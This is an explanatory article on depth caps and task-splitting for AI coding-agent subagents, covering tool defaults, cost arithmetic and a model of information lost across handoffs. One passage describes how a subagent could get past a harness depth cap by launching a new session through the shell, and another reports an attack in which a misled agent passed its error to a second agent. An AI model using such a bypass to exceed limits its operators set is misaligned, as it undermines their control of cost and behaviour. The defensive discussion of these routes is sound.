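# Limits on delegation depth and the splitting of multi-specification tasks for AI coding agents

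## What delegation depth and multi-specification tasks are

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools for reading a codebase, editing files and running tests. The harness, the software around the model, supplies those tools and assembles the text the model receives at each step. Some harnesses also let an agent start other agents and give them parts of the work. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and noted that such delegation was emerging as a tool in its own right. The agent that receives the user's task and is responsible for the result is the main agent, also called the orchestrator or root. Any agent started by another agent is a subagent.

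Delegation depth is the number of layers of agents below the main agent. A specification is one stated requirement on the software that a test or a reviewer can check separately from the others, and a multi-specification task is one whose result must meet two or more specifications. Work can go wrong as it passes from agent to agent, or because one task carries many requirements. Two simple rules are meant to reduce these risks. The first caps delegation depth, and the second splits the task so that each piece carries one requirement.

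### How an agent delegates

Delegation begins with a brief, the instructions that the delegating agent writes for the subagent. The subagent then works in its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, a new subagent does not receive the conversation so far or the files that the main agent has already read. It starts with its standing instructions, the brief, usually the project's instruction files, and a snapshot of the repository's state. The exception is a "fork", which copies the whole conversation. When the subagent finishes, it returns only a summary of its work to the main agent. If several subagents have changed code, the main agent still has to integrate their changes into one working codebase.

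*Subagents*, a chapter of Willison's guide to working with coding agents, reproduces a brief that Claude Code wrote for a subagent. Willison had asked Claude Code to mark the changed characters within each line of his website's diff pages in a darker red or green. The brief asked the subagent to find the templates, Python code, JavaScript and styles behind the existing diff view, and listed directories to search and keywords to try. The subagent returned a summary that gave the file and line numbers (139 to 202) of the Python code. The brief didn't mention the darker colours. This did no harm because the subagent only had to find code, but a subagent that had to write the feature from that brief would have built the wrong thing. Passing a brief down or a result back up is a handoff, and at each handoff the sender chooses what to leave out.

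Test logs and search results can quickly fill a context window, and a subagent keeps them out of the main agent's window. Subagents can also run in parallel, which saves time if their pieces do not depend on each other.

### A password reset built three ways

For example, a website might need a password-reset feature that lets a user ask for a link, receive a token by email and set a new password. This task has four specifications.

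- Token expiry: a reset token stops working 30 minutes after the site issues it.
- Rate limit: the site accepts at most five reset requests an hour for one account.
- Audit log: every reset request, including a refused one, leaves an entry.
- Unchanged login API: the existing login interface accepts and returns exactly what it did before.

A single agent can read the authentication code, write the feature, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone reviews before it enters the codebase. All four specifications stay in the agent's context window throughout, along with every file and error message it has read.

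With flat delegation, the main agent starts four subagents. Three of them build the expiry, the limit and the log. The fourth has nothing to build for the login API, so it writes tests that record the API's current behaviour. The main agent then merges the four results and runs all the tests together.

With nested delegation, subagents start subagents:

```
main agent
├── request protection
│   ├── token expiry
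│   └── rate limit
└── records and compatibility
    ├── audit log
    └── login API tests
```

The rate-limit subagent is the one most likely to break the login API, for instance by putting its limiter in code that the login page shares. It is on a different branch of the tree from the subagent that tests the login API. It sees the user's sentence about login only if the main agent copies that sentence into the request-protection subagent's brief, and the request-protection subagent then copies it into the rate-limit subagent's brief.

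The pieces can also fail together after each has passed its own tests. If the limiter runs before the logging code, a refused request never reaches the log, although the limiter works and the log records everything that does reach it. *Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, says that two pieces may run side by side only if neither writes a file that the other reads or writes. The slides add that agents sharing a rule that is still changing depend on each other even when their files differ. Separate working copies of the repository prevent agents from overwriting each other's edits but do not remove this dependence, so the slides require the system-level tests to run again after every merge.

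### Counting depth and fan-out

Delegation depth is the number of delegation layers below the main agent. The single agent above has depth 0, the flat version has depth 1 and the nested version has depth 2. Fan-out is the number of subagents that one agent starts, which is four in the flat version and two for each delegating agent in the nested version. In OpenAI's API for multi-agent runs, an agent's name shows its depth. For example, `/root/reviewer/tester` is two layers below `/root`.

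Not all sources count depth this way. OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Subagents* numbers the root session 0, and Anthropic counts layers below the main conversation, so both match the definition here. *AgentSpawn* (2026), a design for agents that start others during long coding tasks, proposes a limit of three levels (parent, child and grandchild), which is depth 2 here. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) counts the main agent as a tier, so two tiers there are depth 1. *OrchestraBench* (2026), a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, uses "depth" for the number of steps in a pipeline. It found that errors of meaning spread further in longer pipelines, but that result does not measure delegation layers.

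### Reasons for a depth cap

The reason toolmakers give most often for limiting delegation depth is runaway growth. Anthropic first let Claude Code's subagents start subagents of their own in June 2026, and the release note, *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026), says these chains are capped "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), which describes a system where every subagent has the full powers of its parent, gives much the same reason for its own limit.

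The arithmetic is short. If every agent above the lowest layer starts *f* subagents, a tree of depth *d* holds 1 + *f* + *f*² + … + *f*^*d* agents. With a fan-out of 4:

| Depth | Agents in the lowest layer | Agents in the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 21 |
| 3 | 64 | 85 |
| 4 | 256 | 341 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,365 |

The maxima of 1,365 and 85 correspond to Claude Code's original cap of five layers and its current default of three. Real runs stay far below the larger figure. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined 354 runs for each of three coding agents. Averaged across the three, the number of subagents created per task rose with difficulty from about 16 to about 68, and the peak number running at once rose from 6 to about 22. Codex's average peaks were only between 1.2 and 3.

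The size of a tree depends on fan-out as well as depth. A tree of depth 5 with a fan-out of 2 has 63 agents, fewer than the 85 in a tree of depth 3 with a fan-out of 4. An agent can also start four subagents, wait for them, and start four more, so the *f* in the formula has to count all eight. Some tools therefore limit width as well. OpenClaw, an agent harness, restricts how many active children each agent may have, to prevent one orchestrator from fanning out indefinitely. OpenAI warns in the Codex documentation that deeper recursion can turn a broadly worded instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out, which uses more tokens (the units of text that a model processes and users pay for), takes longer and puts more load on the user's machine. A limit on how many agents run at once does not replace a depth cap, because work that has to wait for a free slot can still start later and add to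 the cost.

Runaway delegation can happen without fan-out. An agent may pass its entire task to a subagent with the same prompt, which does the same again, so that no agent in the chain does any work. *LCM* (2026), a paper on managing agents' context, proposes to prevent this without a depth cap. Each agent must delegate strictly less than its own responsibility, so the chain must end with an agent doing the work. No runaway delegation occurred in the paper's evaluation. The proposal is a fair objection to the claim that only a fixed cap makes delegation stop, but it does less to limit cost, since a tree that must end somewhere can still grow very large first.

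Another reason for a cap is that intent can be lost along the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) describes how an agent complies with any request that does not trip one of its safety rules, without checking whether the request still makes sense. In a chain from A to B to C, a small misreading at B then becomes C's instruction, and each agent behaves as what the paper calls an "unthinking router". Rong He distinguishes between the loss when a brief fails to convey what the delegating agent wanted and the loss when a summary omits what the subagent found. In the password-reset tree, the request-protection subagent could drop the login rule on the way down. It could also fail to report, on the way up, that the limiter now covers the login page. In He's model, each added layer brings one more brief and one more summary, and the chances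 of information surviving each step are multiplied together. The size of these losses in practice would have to be measured.

The same model also gives a reason to allow depth. Only the main agent's context lasts through the whole task, and a mistake that gets into it tends to stay. A main agent working alone on 1,000 findings takes in all of them, while in an even tree of depth 2 it takes in ten summaries, because each agent above the lowest layer deals with ten items. A cap on depth therefore removes some of the main agent's protection against lasting mistakes.

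The last reason is that deeper delegation makes it harder to trace who decided what. Suppose the login page starts turning users away after the release. With a single agent, the decision that caused the fault is in one transcript. In the nested tree, it may be in the main agent's brief or the brief one layer down, or the rate-limit subagent may have made it unprompted. In an interactive Claude Code session, only the top-level subagent's summary returns to the user, who would have to search the other transcripts for the decision. Tomašev and colleagues argue that such opacity makes it hard to tell incompetence from malice and spreads responsibility until nobody clearly holds it, which is why governance documents address delegation chains.

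### Reasons for splitting by specification

The main argument for giving each piece of work one specification is that someone can then check the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may delegate a piece only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the piece is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent splits it again, and it stops when each piece matches an available check, such as an automated unit test. For example, the agent would split "Build a secure password reset" into pieces that can be verified, such as "A token issued 31 minutes ago does not work".

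The UT Austin slides describe an Anthropic experiment in which work stalled because the agents lacked separate checks. Sixteen agents were writing a compiler, and all had the same goal of making the Linux kernel boot. They all hit the same first bug and their fixes conflicted, so sixteen agents did no better than one. Progress resumed when the harness compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one, which gave each agent its own test and different failures to work on.

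Splitting a task also produces intermediate results that can be checked. *OrchestraBench* had Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve small three-step arithmetic problems, either by splitting them or by answering in one step. Both methods always produced the right answer, but all the intermediate results were available to check when the model split the problem, compared with only 37% when it answered in one step. The problems were too easy to show whether splitting prevents errors, but the result shows that a correct answer can come without the intermediate results needed to audit it or repair part of it.

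Probability supplies the other argument, and it is easy to overstate. Suppose that an agent meets each of ten specifications with probability 0.95, and that the ten outcomes are independent. The chance that it meets all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

An agent that meets each of ten specifications with probability 0.95 fails at least one of them in about four runs out of ten. Giving each specification to a separate agent doesn't change this failure rate if each agent still succeeds with probability 0.95, because the probability of meeting all ten is still 0.95^10.

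The figure improves once a check follows each piece. Let the check be perfect, and let a failed piece have one fresh attempt with the same 0.95 chance. A piece now fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and the chance that all ten succeed is

(1 − 0.0025)¹⁰ ≈ 0.975.

If a check instead reports only that something in the whole task is wrong, and the agent then makes one complete second attempt, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.60)² ≈ 0.84. This also takes more work, because the agent redoes about four pieces on average instead of half a piece. The gain therefore comes from knowing which specification failed and repairing only that one. A single agent with ten separate tests could also get most of this gain.

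Every assumption in this calculation is generous:

- Independence. If failures tend to fall in the same runs, the chance of meeting all ten without retries can be as high as 95%; if they avoid each other, it can be as low as 50%.
- A perfect check. If the check misses half of the failures, the result with retries drops from 97.5% to about 77%.
- A fresh retry. An agent that misread the specification may misread it again in the same way, and then the retry adds nothing.
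- No interference. The repair of one piece must not break another, and integration must add no errors of its own. The password reset already violates this, since three of its four pieces can damage the login API.
- An unchanged success rate. A narrow brief might help an agent concentrate, or it might withhold something the agent needed. At 0.93 per piece the ten together succeed 48% of the time without retries, and at 0.97 they succeed 74% of the time.

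The last of these most needs evidence, because a two-point shift in either direction changes the result by more than ten.

### Where the two rules conflict

Splitting produces the small, self-contained pieces that Anthropic and OpenAI advise users to give to subagents. A developer who follows the splitting rule therefore creates opportunities to delegate, and the depth cap limits how many layers of delegation can follow. If an agent may start at most four subagents, ten single-specification subtasks do not fit in one layer below it, so either the tree goes to depth 2 or some subtasks have to stay together. Raising the fan-out to ten keeps the tree flat, but then the main agent has to write ten briefs, read ten summaries and integrate ten changes. "Contract-first decomposition" can also lead to further delegation, because an agent that receives a piece too vague to verify has to split it again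 and may well delegate the resulting pieces.

The conflict comes from treating a subtask and a subagent as the same thing, which Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to in *Spine*. Their system lets one agent mark the start of a subtask, work on it, submit a result and return to the larger task. The agent can also nest subtasks. Before each model call, the harness replaces the details of finished subtasks with their results and keeps the details of unfinished ones. This gives the agent much of the clean context that a subagent would have provided, without requiring a second agent to understand a brief. The agent can still delegate independent work that can run in parallel.

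The motivating case is a version migration of Nushell, a command shell. While updating the parser, the agent needs to check that certain parts still compile, and afterwards it needs only a result such as "targeted crates compile". An agent that delegated such steps spent much of its effort on coordination. In one stage of the migration, it tried fourteen times to create subagents, was refused three times because too many were already running, and issued twelve calls to wait for results. This is a single trace, chosen to make a point, but a parent agent has nothing to do while its next step depends on a subagent's answer.

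Some tasks are also too small to be worth delegating. Tomašev and colleagues describe a complexity floor, below which writing the brief and checking the outcome take more effort than the task is worth. *AgentSpawn* puts the break-even point for its own design at subtasks that would take a single agent more than 15 minutes. Willison warns against splitting work among dozens of specialist subagents, since a main agent with room left in its context can review and debug its own output.

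The password reset probably falls below that floor. One agent can build and test the token expiry, move on to the rate limit and then the audit log, and run the login tests after each step. This splits the task into four pieces at delegation depth 0. The work takes longer because the pieces run one after another, and the context window keeps filling unless the harness clears finished work from it.

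## Depth limits in coding tools in use

By default, Claude Code allows up to three layers of subagents below the main agent. Anthropic has changed this limit three times since June 2026, from one layer to five, back to one, and then to three. Guides written a few weeks apart therefore give different limits, and each may have been right when it was published.

### Claude Code's default since June 2026

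Claude Code subagents could not start other subagents until version 2.1.172, released on 10 June 2026. According to Anthropic's release notes, *v2.1.172*, subagents can nest "up to 5 levels deep". The feature was on by default. Kno2gether, a site that publishes guides to AI tools, told readers to check that it worked before building on it, because Anthropic's reference documentation still ruled nesting out.

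Anthropic added restrictions over the next six weeks. On 7 July it reported in its changelog that agents had become less likely to hand their entire task to another subagent. On 17 July it limited each session to 200 subagents, "to stop runaway delegation loops". Two days later it changed the model's instructions. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), a third-party summary of that release, Claude should not start agents unless the user asks for them, and a task with several parts is not automatically a reason to do so. Claude can still split a task by specification, but it should normally work through the pieces itself.

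Version 2.1.217 followed on 21 July, allowing at most 20 subagents to run at once and turning nesting off by default. The next release after 22 July raised the default depth to three, and it was still three in late November.

| Date in 2026 | Default depth | Limits on the number of subagents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 5 | |
| 17 July | 5 | 200 per session in total |
| 21 July | 1 | 20 running at once, added to the 200 |
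| Next release after 22 July | 3 | |
| Late November | 3 | 20 running at once, no limit on the total |

Users can change the depth limit with `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH`, which sets the number of subagent layers allowed below the main conversation. A value of 1 turns nesting off. In July, when the default was 1, Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates*, showed readers how to permit nesting by setting the value to 2. The default is now 3, so the same setting lowers the limit.

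The limit of 20 serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's original cap of five layers, since it stops one message from starting an unbounded number of background agents. Anthropic gave no reason in the changelog for lowering the cap to one layer or for raising it to three. The limit of 20 may have made deeper trees safe enough to allow again, but this is a guess.

### Defaults in other tools

OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default depth of five, which is also the maximum, and users can lower it to as little as one. In Nous Research's Hermes Agent, subagents cannot delegate unless the user raises the limit, which has no maximum. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* describes cost as the practical limit.

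| Tool | Date of the figures | Default depth | Default limit on subagents at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Late November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session |
| OpenClaw | Late October 2026 | 5 | 5 active per agent |
| Hermes Agent | Late October 2026 | 1 | 10 per agent |

OpenAI's Codex also has a configurable depth cap. When Claude Code first allowed nesting, Kno2gether noted that Codex put nesting behind a configuration key, `agents.max_depth`. OpenAI is cautious about nesting because of repeated fan-out.

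These reasons support having a cap but do little to show what it should be. Nous Research keeps delegation flat, at one layer, to prevent runaway recursion, but a limit of three or five layers would also prevent it. The right limit depends on how much useful work the extra layers do, how much they cost, and how much information they lose, which experiments would have to measure. Anthropic, OpenClaw and Nous Research cite no such measurements for their default depths.

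Nous Research does offer evidence for a different limit, which allows Hermes Agent only two subagents in total when it runs once from the command line and then exits. In benchmark runs of this kind, Nous Research found that agents used most of their subagents to review their own work again, and few to do work in parallel. Each reviewer had to process a new system prompt and reread the repository. Nous Research doesn't report how many runs it examined or whether the extra reviews caught any errors, so the finding explains how the limit reduces token use but doesn't show that quality held up.

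### How a harness enforces the cap

A language model normally starts a subagent by calling a tool that the harness provides. Claude Code enforces its depth cap by withholding this tool, named Agent, from subagents at the maximum depth. Each of these subagents has to do its work itself and return one summary.

Suppose a reviewer subagent examines the pull request for the password reset and finds six possible faults. Anthropic recommends nesting for this kind of job, with the reviewer starting one verifier for each finding. Under the default limit, the six verifiers run at depth 2. If the user has set the limit to 1, the reviewer doesn't receive the Agent tool, so the user still gets a review, but the same agent makes and checks all six findings.

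OpenClaw and Hermes Agent use the same method. In OpenClaw, only agents above the last layer receive tools for starting subagents and inspecting their sessions. If the user changes the limit, existing sessions gain or lose these tools to match. In Hermes Agent, even after the user has raised the limit, a subagent can delegate only if its parent started it in the "orchestrator" role. A separate switch turns that role off everywhere.

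Withholding the tool is more reliable than telling the model not to delegate, because the model cannot ignore the restriction. It also avoids calls that are bound to fail. Claude Code makes one exception, for forks. A fork at the depth limit still has the Agent tool in its list, but the tool returns an error. The likely reason is that removing the tool would make forks more expensive to start. A fork reuses text that the model has already processed, which requires its instructions and tool list to match the parent's exactly.

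However, withholding the tool for starting subagents blocks only one way to delegate further. Many subagents can run shell commands, and the command `claude -p` starts a new Claude Code session. Anthropic evidently expects some sessions to be started inside others, because on 3 November 2026 it added a setting that controls which session ID the inner one uses. A cap that counts layers below a main conversation may not count the inner session. Users who depend on the cap can block `claude -p`, because Claude Code lets them block individual shell commands for both the main agent and its subagents.

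### Why a depth cap does not limit cost

With nesting turned off, a Claude Code session can still run 20 subagents at once and replace each one when it finishes. If each takes three minutes, the session runs 400 subagents in an hour, all at depth 1. A tree of depth 3 in which every agent starts two others has only 14 subagents. If a subagent costs 50 cents, the flat session costs $200 and the deeper tree costs $7, excluding the main agent.

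OpenClaw shows what happens when another limit changes and the depth cap stays the same. In early September 2026, OpenClaw allowed eight subagents to run at once across the whole system. By late October the limit of eight applied separately to each agent that starts subagents. The default depth was five and the limit on active children was five per agent at both dates. Under the new rule, the five layers can hold

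5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

active subagents. The limit of eight has no effect at these settings, because an agent reaches its limit of five children first. A real task is very unlikely to fill such a tree, but the depth cap and the limit on children would both permit it. Under the September rule, no more than eight could have been running at any moment.

Nous Research also warns its users that the number of subagents multiplies with each layer. If they raise the depth to three and let each agent run three subagents at once, the lowest layer can hold 27 subagents. At the default of ten subagents per agent, it could hold 1,000.

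A limit on concurrent agents slows spending without capping the total, and Claude Code's limit has exceptions. When 20 subagents are already running, an attempt to start another fails with an error message that includes an instruction not to retry. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) reports that Claude then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the limit. The limit doesn't apply when a finished subagent resumes or when the user starts a fork by hand, so more than 20 can run at once. Sessions in "ultracode" mode are exempt. Agents in a workflow, a feature for coordinating tens or hundreds of agents, have separate limits.

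Only the limit of 200 subagents per session, which Anthropic no longer applies, capped the total directly. It counted every subagent that Claude started, at any depth, until the user cleared the conversation. Under that limit, the flat session above would have stopped halfway.

The cost of running a fixed number of subagents can still vary, because one may finish in two steps and another may take hundreds. By default, Hermes Agent stops each subagent after 250 rounds of tool use and reports to the parent agent that the work is incomplete. Nous Research also tried a time limit of 300 seconds, later raised to 600, but dropped it because it kept stopping subagents that were busy with long code reviews or slow reasoning. The current version instead intervenes when a subagent has made no progress for several minutes.

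The most direct control is a spending limit, such as Claude Code's `--max-budget-usd`. According to Ishikawa, background subagents could at one time keep running after the session had reached its budget. Since version 2.1.217, Claude Code stops background subagents when the budget is reached and refuses to start new ones. Stopping them can leave a change half finished, so a user with a tight budget has a reason to limit the number of subagents as well.

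### Anthropic's advice to fold subagents into the main agent

A depth cap does not affect whether the first layer of subagents was worth having. Anthropic took up that question in October 2026 in *Building agents*, where Diane Sarkis advises companies to consider moving work from subagents back into the main agent. The advice covers more than coding, since it is for agents that companies build on Anthropic's platform, many of which serve customers.

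Sarkis describes a design that Anthropic often sees in proposals. One component classifies what the user wants, a fixed series of steps handles the request, users are sorted into segments with separate recommendation branches, and an orchestrator sits on top. Anthropic often responds that the model no longer needs most of this structure, and that one clear system prompt, four or five simple tools for fetching data, and firm checks on the output would cover most of the use case.

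Sarkis attributes many unnecessary subagents to the way companies are organised. Each team builds an agent for its own product, and the company then joins these agents together. This is an example of Conway's law, the observation that organisations tend to build systems that mirror their own structure. Anthropic's criticism of splitting work this way does not carry over directly to splitting it by specification, because a split by specification follows requirements that someone can check rather than the boundaries between teams. The criticism does apply if a developer gives every specification a permanent specialist agent, whether or not the work needs one.

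As an alternative, Anthropic recommends a single agent with skills, which are sets of instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for them. The agent doesn't have to keep every instruction in context all the time or brief a second agent. In comparisons across several companies' deployments, Anthropic found that this design often produced better results than either subagents or one long prompt containing everything, and that it often cost less per task and responded faster. At one company, about a dozen specialist subagents behind the customer-facing agent made it hard to keep a consistent tone, and the added delay hurt the experience for users.

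These comparisons are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Sarkis does not report the number of deployments, their scores or the size of the savings, and the words "frequently" and "often" allow for cases where subagents did better. The deployments also came from Anthropic's customers, and a company that asks for help with its design may have a worse design than most. The results are still evidence against the assumption that using a specialist agent for each kind of problem improves quality.

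Anthropic continues to recommend subagents under any of three conditions:

- A single agent's performance gets measurably worse because its context window has filled up.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh context that nobody needs afterwards.
- A single agent struggles to choose the right tool, or its system prompt contains conflicting instructions.

Sarkis also says that subagents work well for verification and for giving different parts of a system different permissions. This fits the example of the reviewer and its verifiers. In its guidance for Claude Code, Anthropic similarly suggests staying in the main conversation when planning, implementation and testing share a lot of context, or when the user wants a quick, targeted change. The password reset meets the first condition because all four of its specifications depend on the same authentication code.

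Anthropic published a migration kit with the article. The kit identifies the patterns in an existing agent, evaluates alternatives and verifies which works best, and users can try it on a mock system before running it on their own agent. Anthropic does not advise companies to delete subagents on principle. A coding team could similarly run the same past changes with and without a given subagent, then compare failed specifications, cost and time before deciding whether to remove it.

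## How much information each layer of delegation loses

In September 2026, Rong He estimated from public records of agent runs that adding one layer of subagents loses a little under half of the findings that a single agent would have carried into its answer. The estimate rests mainly on web research runs. Other experiments from 2026 trace much of the loss to how agents pass on information and which language models they use.

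### The yield model

A finding is one piece of information that a task needs, such as a fact from a web page, the contents of a file or a test result. Yield is the expected number of findings that reach the final answer. If an agent takes in 100 findings and each has a 12% chance of reaching the final answer, the yield is 12.

Rong He assumes that an agent that takes in *b* items keeps each of them with probability

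*r*(*b*) = *C* · *b*^(−*δ*).

*C* is the chance that an item survives one summary when it is the only item. The exponent *δ* (delta) sets how fast that chance falls as the agent takes in more items. If *δ* were 0, the number of items would make no difference, and if it were 1, having ten times as many items would make each one a tenth as likely to survive.

A single agent takes in all *N* findings and writes the answer, so its yield is *N* · *r*(*N*) = *C* · *N*^(1−*δ*).

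For a tree of agents, let *k* be the number of tiers, which is one more than the delegation depth. In an even tree each agent takes in *b* = *N*^(1/*k*) items. A finding has to survive *k* summaries on its way up, with the final answer as the last one. Since *b*^*k* = *N*, the chance of surviving them all is

*r*(*b*)^*k* = *C*^*k* · *b*^(−*δk*) = *C*^*k* · *N*^(−*δ*).

Each layer of subagents also needs briefs. Let *μ* (mu) be the probability that a subagent's work matches what the delegating agent wanted. There are *k* − 1 briefs between the main agent and an agent in the lowest tier, so the yield is

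*Y* = *C*^*k* · *μ*^(*k*−1) · *N*^(1−*δ*).

The term with *N* is the same for every tree. With *δ* = 0.34, a single agent that takes in 100 findings has a crowding factor of 100^(−0.34) ≈ 0.21. An agent that takes in ten has a factor of about 0.46, but in a two-tier tree that factor applies twice to each finding, and 0.46² is again about 0.21. Smaller contexts therefore recover none of the crowding loss. Each added tier also multiplies the yield by *Cμ*, which cannot exceed 1, so under this formula a tree never delivers more than a single agent.

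That conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. If an agent could summarise up to ten items with almost no loss and began to drop them only beyond that, two tiers of agents summarising ten items each would carry nearly all of 100 findings, while a single agent would lose many. Rong He advises giving each agent as many items as it can summarise with almost no loss.

### How Rong He measured the constants

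To estimate *δ*, Rong He used 600 records of a deep-research agent that searches the web, receives about ten results per search and chooses which pages to open. In the median run, the agent found about 127 pages and used 8. Hard questions might lead an agent both to find more pages and to use more of them, so Rong He also followed 98,768 individual pages, grouped them by how many page openings the agent had left when they arrived, and compared pages within each group. In the group with three to six openings left, the agent used 8.0% of the pages that arrived when it had found 5 to 15 pages, and 1.8% of those that arrived when it had found more than 250. The fit across all groups gives *δ* = 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.38. Rong He says the rate falls without interruption in every group, but in two of the five groups it rises again in the fullest contexts.

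Measuring *C* requires cases where an agent took in exactly one item, so Rong He used the 550 of 16,082 search steps that returned a single result. A result counted as kept if the agent's next turn mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title, which happened 57.1% of the time. Irrelevant results that the agent ignored count as lost, so *C* probably understates how much an agent can retain.

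The value of *μ* comes from MAST-Data, a public collection of 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks, labelled for fourteen kinds of failure. One category, inter-agent misalignment, appears in 53.3% of the runs. *ToMAS* (2026) defines it as failure to coordinate because agents do not correctly track, interpret or respond to each other's roles, knowledge or intentions. A run can contain a few handoffs or dozens, so Rong He counted the handoffs in 1,012 usable runs and estimated a failure rate per handoff, after allowing for each framework's baseline. The rate is 6.1%, or about one handoff in sixteen, which gives *μ* = 0.939. Runs of ChatDev, a framework for writing software, have a median of 14 handoffs. At 6.1% each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.939^14 ≈ 59%, close to the 62% of ChatDev runs labelled with this failure.

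This is the least certain of the three constants. Nearly all the evidence that failures rise with the number of handoffs comes from one framework, Magentic. The failure category also covers more than misread briefs. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists conversations that restart and lose their context, and agents whose actions do not match their own reasoning. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model assigned the labels. Rong He also points out two biases that make *μ* too low. Runs in trouble tend to loop and so log more handoffs, and the formula treats a misdirected subagent's work as worthless when some of it is usually usable.

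### Why two or three tiers still come out best

With these constants, each added tier multiplies the yield by 0.571 × 0.939 ≈ 0.536. The table shows the formula's results for 100 findings. Its last two columns are based on an assumed 2% error rate among the items an agent takes in.

| Tiers (*k*) | Delegation depth | Findings in the answer | Items the main agent takes in | Chance that none of those items is wrong | Findings × chance |
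|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.9 | 100 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.4 | 10 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.4 | about 4.6 | 91% | 3.1 |

Judged on yield alone, the single agent is better. Rong He also credits depth with protecting the main agent's context from lasting mistakes. Removing an old item from that context is expensive because providers charge less for text the model has already processed, and a deletion forces the model to process everything after it again. *Context Has a Price* (2026) gives an example in which 5,000 tokens of later text follow an unneeded 1,000-token output, and reused text is charged at a tenth of the normal rate. Over ten more requests, deleting the output saves the equivalent of 1,000 full-price tokens but costs 4,500, and it breaks even after 45 requests.

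If *ε* is the probability that an item is wrong, the chance that the main agent takes in no wrong item is (1 − *ε*)^(*N*^(1/*k*)). Rong He multiplies this chance by the yield and looks for the number of tiers that maximizes the product. The optimum is two tiers for coding sessions of median size (22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex) and three for the largest 1% of sessions. With *ε* at 2%, the optimum is still three tiers for a task with 10,000 findings and four for a task with a million. Four is the number Claude Code's default limit allows.

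The case for those extra tiers is less well supported than the yield formula itself. With 100 findings, two tiers beat one only if more than about 0.7% of the findings are wrong. Rong He took the error rate from tool calls in coding sessions, 4% to 5% of which return an error. But an error message is visible and does much less harm than a false statement that looks true. The formula also treats the whole task as failed if one item is wrong. Rong He acknowledges both problems. If cost is ignored, the formula makes two or more tiers the best choice for 70.1% of 7,244 coding sessions, but only 7.8% of them used any subagents.

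Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes a subagent's errors disappear when the subagent finishes. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026), an attacker misled one agent, which then reported its conclusion to a second agent that could not see the source. Across five strong models tested as the second agent, the error was repeated in 751 of 757 cases. None of the five made the error when they were also given the source. A main agent that reads ten summaries may therefore still pick up the subagents' errors.

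### What the crossover at 403 findings means

Every tree in the table has the same 100 findings, but Rong He also compares trees that cost the same. In the coding sessions, a single agent's bill grew roughly as *N*^1.39, so twice as many findings cost about 2.6 times as much. Splitting the work keeps each context short, and the money saved can pay for more findings.

With the budget a single agent needs to take in 403 findings, a two-tier tree can take in about 1,040. Both deliver about 30, because the single agent keeps a larger share of what it takes in. The single agent delivers more on smaller budgets, and the tree delivers more on larger ones. Given the same 403 findings, the tree would deliver only about 16 and cost about a third as much.

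The tree therefore has an advantage only when the task can use the extra findings. A survey of a large subject can nearly always use more sources, but a bug fix that depends on 60 facts gains nothing from a budget that would cover 1,040.

The threshold is also uncertain. Leaving out the loss from briefs lowers it from 403 to 246. Without that loss, using each product's own cost growth gives a threshold of 145 for Claude Code and 477 for Codex. The median coding session is far below all of these figures, and only about 4.5% of sessions exceed 403.

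### From web research to code

Rong He is the paper's only author, and two of its three datasets come from the same author's earlier study. The data and scripts are public, so others can check the arithmetic. A more serious problem is that *C* and *δ* describe a research agent choosing among web pages. None of the coding sessions Rong He examined used nested delegation, so they can't be used to measure how much information a second or third layer loses in software work.

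Rong He also measured *C* at a search step. An agent that receives search results need not mention them all in its next turn, whereas a subagent writes its report specifically to inform another agent. The report is also a different kind of object, since one report may contain ten findings.

The near-halving of the yield could disappear under an equally defensible reading of Rong He's data. For batches of 5 to 41 search results, the agent's next turn named about a third of them, regardless of batch size. For ten results the figure was 35.4%, while the fitted formula gives 26%. With the observed figure, a two-tier tree yields 100 × 0.354² × 0.939 ≈ 11.8 findings, almost the same as the 11.9 that the formula gives for a single agent. Neither calculation measures subagents' reports.

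Code also differs from research notes because it persists in files. If the rate-limit subagent in the password-reset example fails to report that its limiter covers the login page, the change is still in the repository. The main agent can read the code or run the login tests to find what the summary left out, if it has some reason to check. Reasons for a decision and failed approaches are easier to lose, because they may exist only in the subagent's transcript.

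Files do less to prevent information loss when an orchestrator passes instructions to a subagent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a case where Claude Opus 4.8, as orchestrator, delegated the coding of a contract-review tool. The orchestrator's instructions specified that the contents of an attached file would arrive in a field named `file_data`, but its brief to the subagent mentioned optional files without giving the field name. The subagent wrote code that looked for `content`, `data` or `b64`, so the finished tool never read the contract. Workspace files persisted between the subagent's calls, but the field name was in the orchestrator's own instructions.

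Rewording can also weaken a requirement that does get through. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a fixed restriction survived in all 120 trials when the next agent received it directly. The share fell to 65.8% both when the handoff put a deadline in front of the restriction and when a summary left the unresolved approval to the next agent. This favours copying a coding task's specification word for word into each brief over paraphrasing it.

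### Passing history by reference

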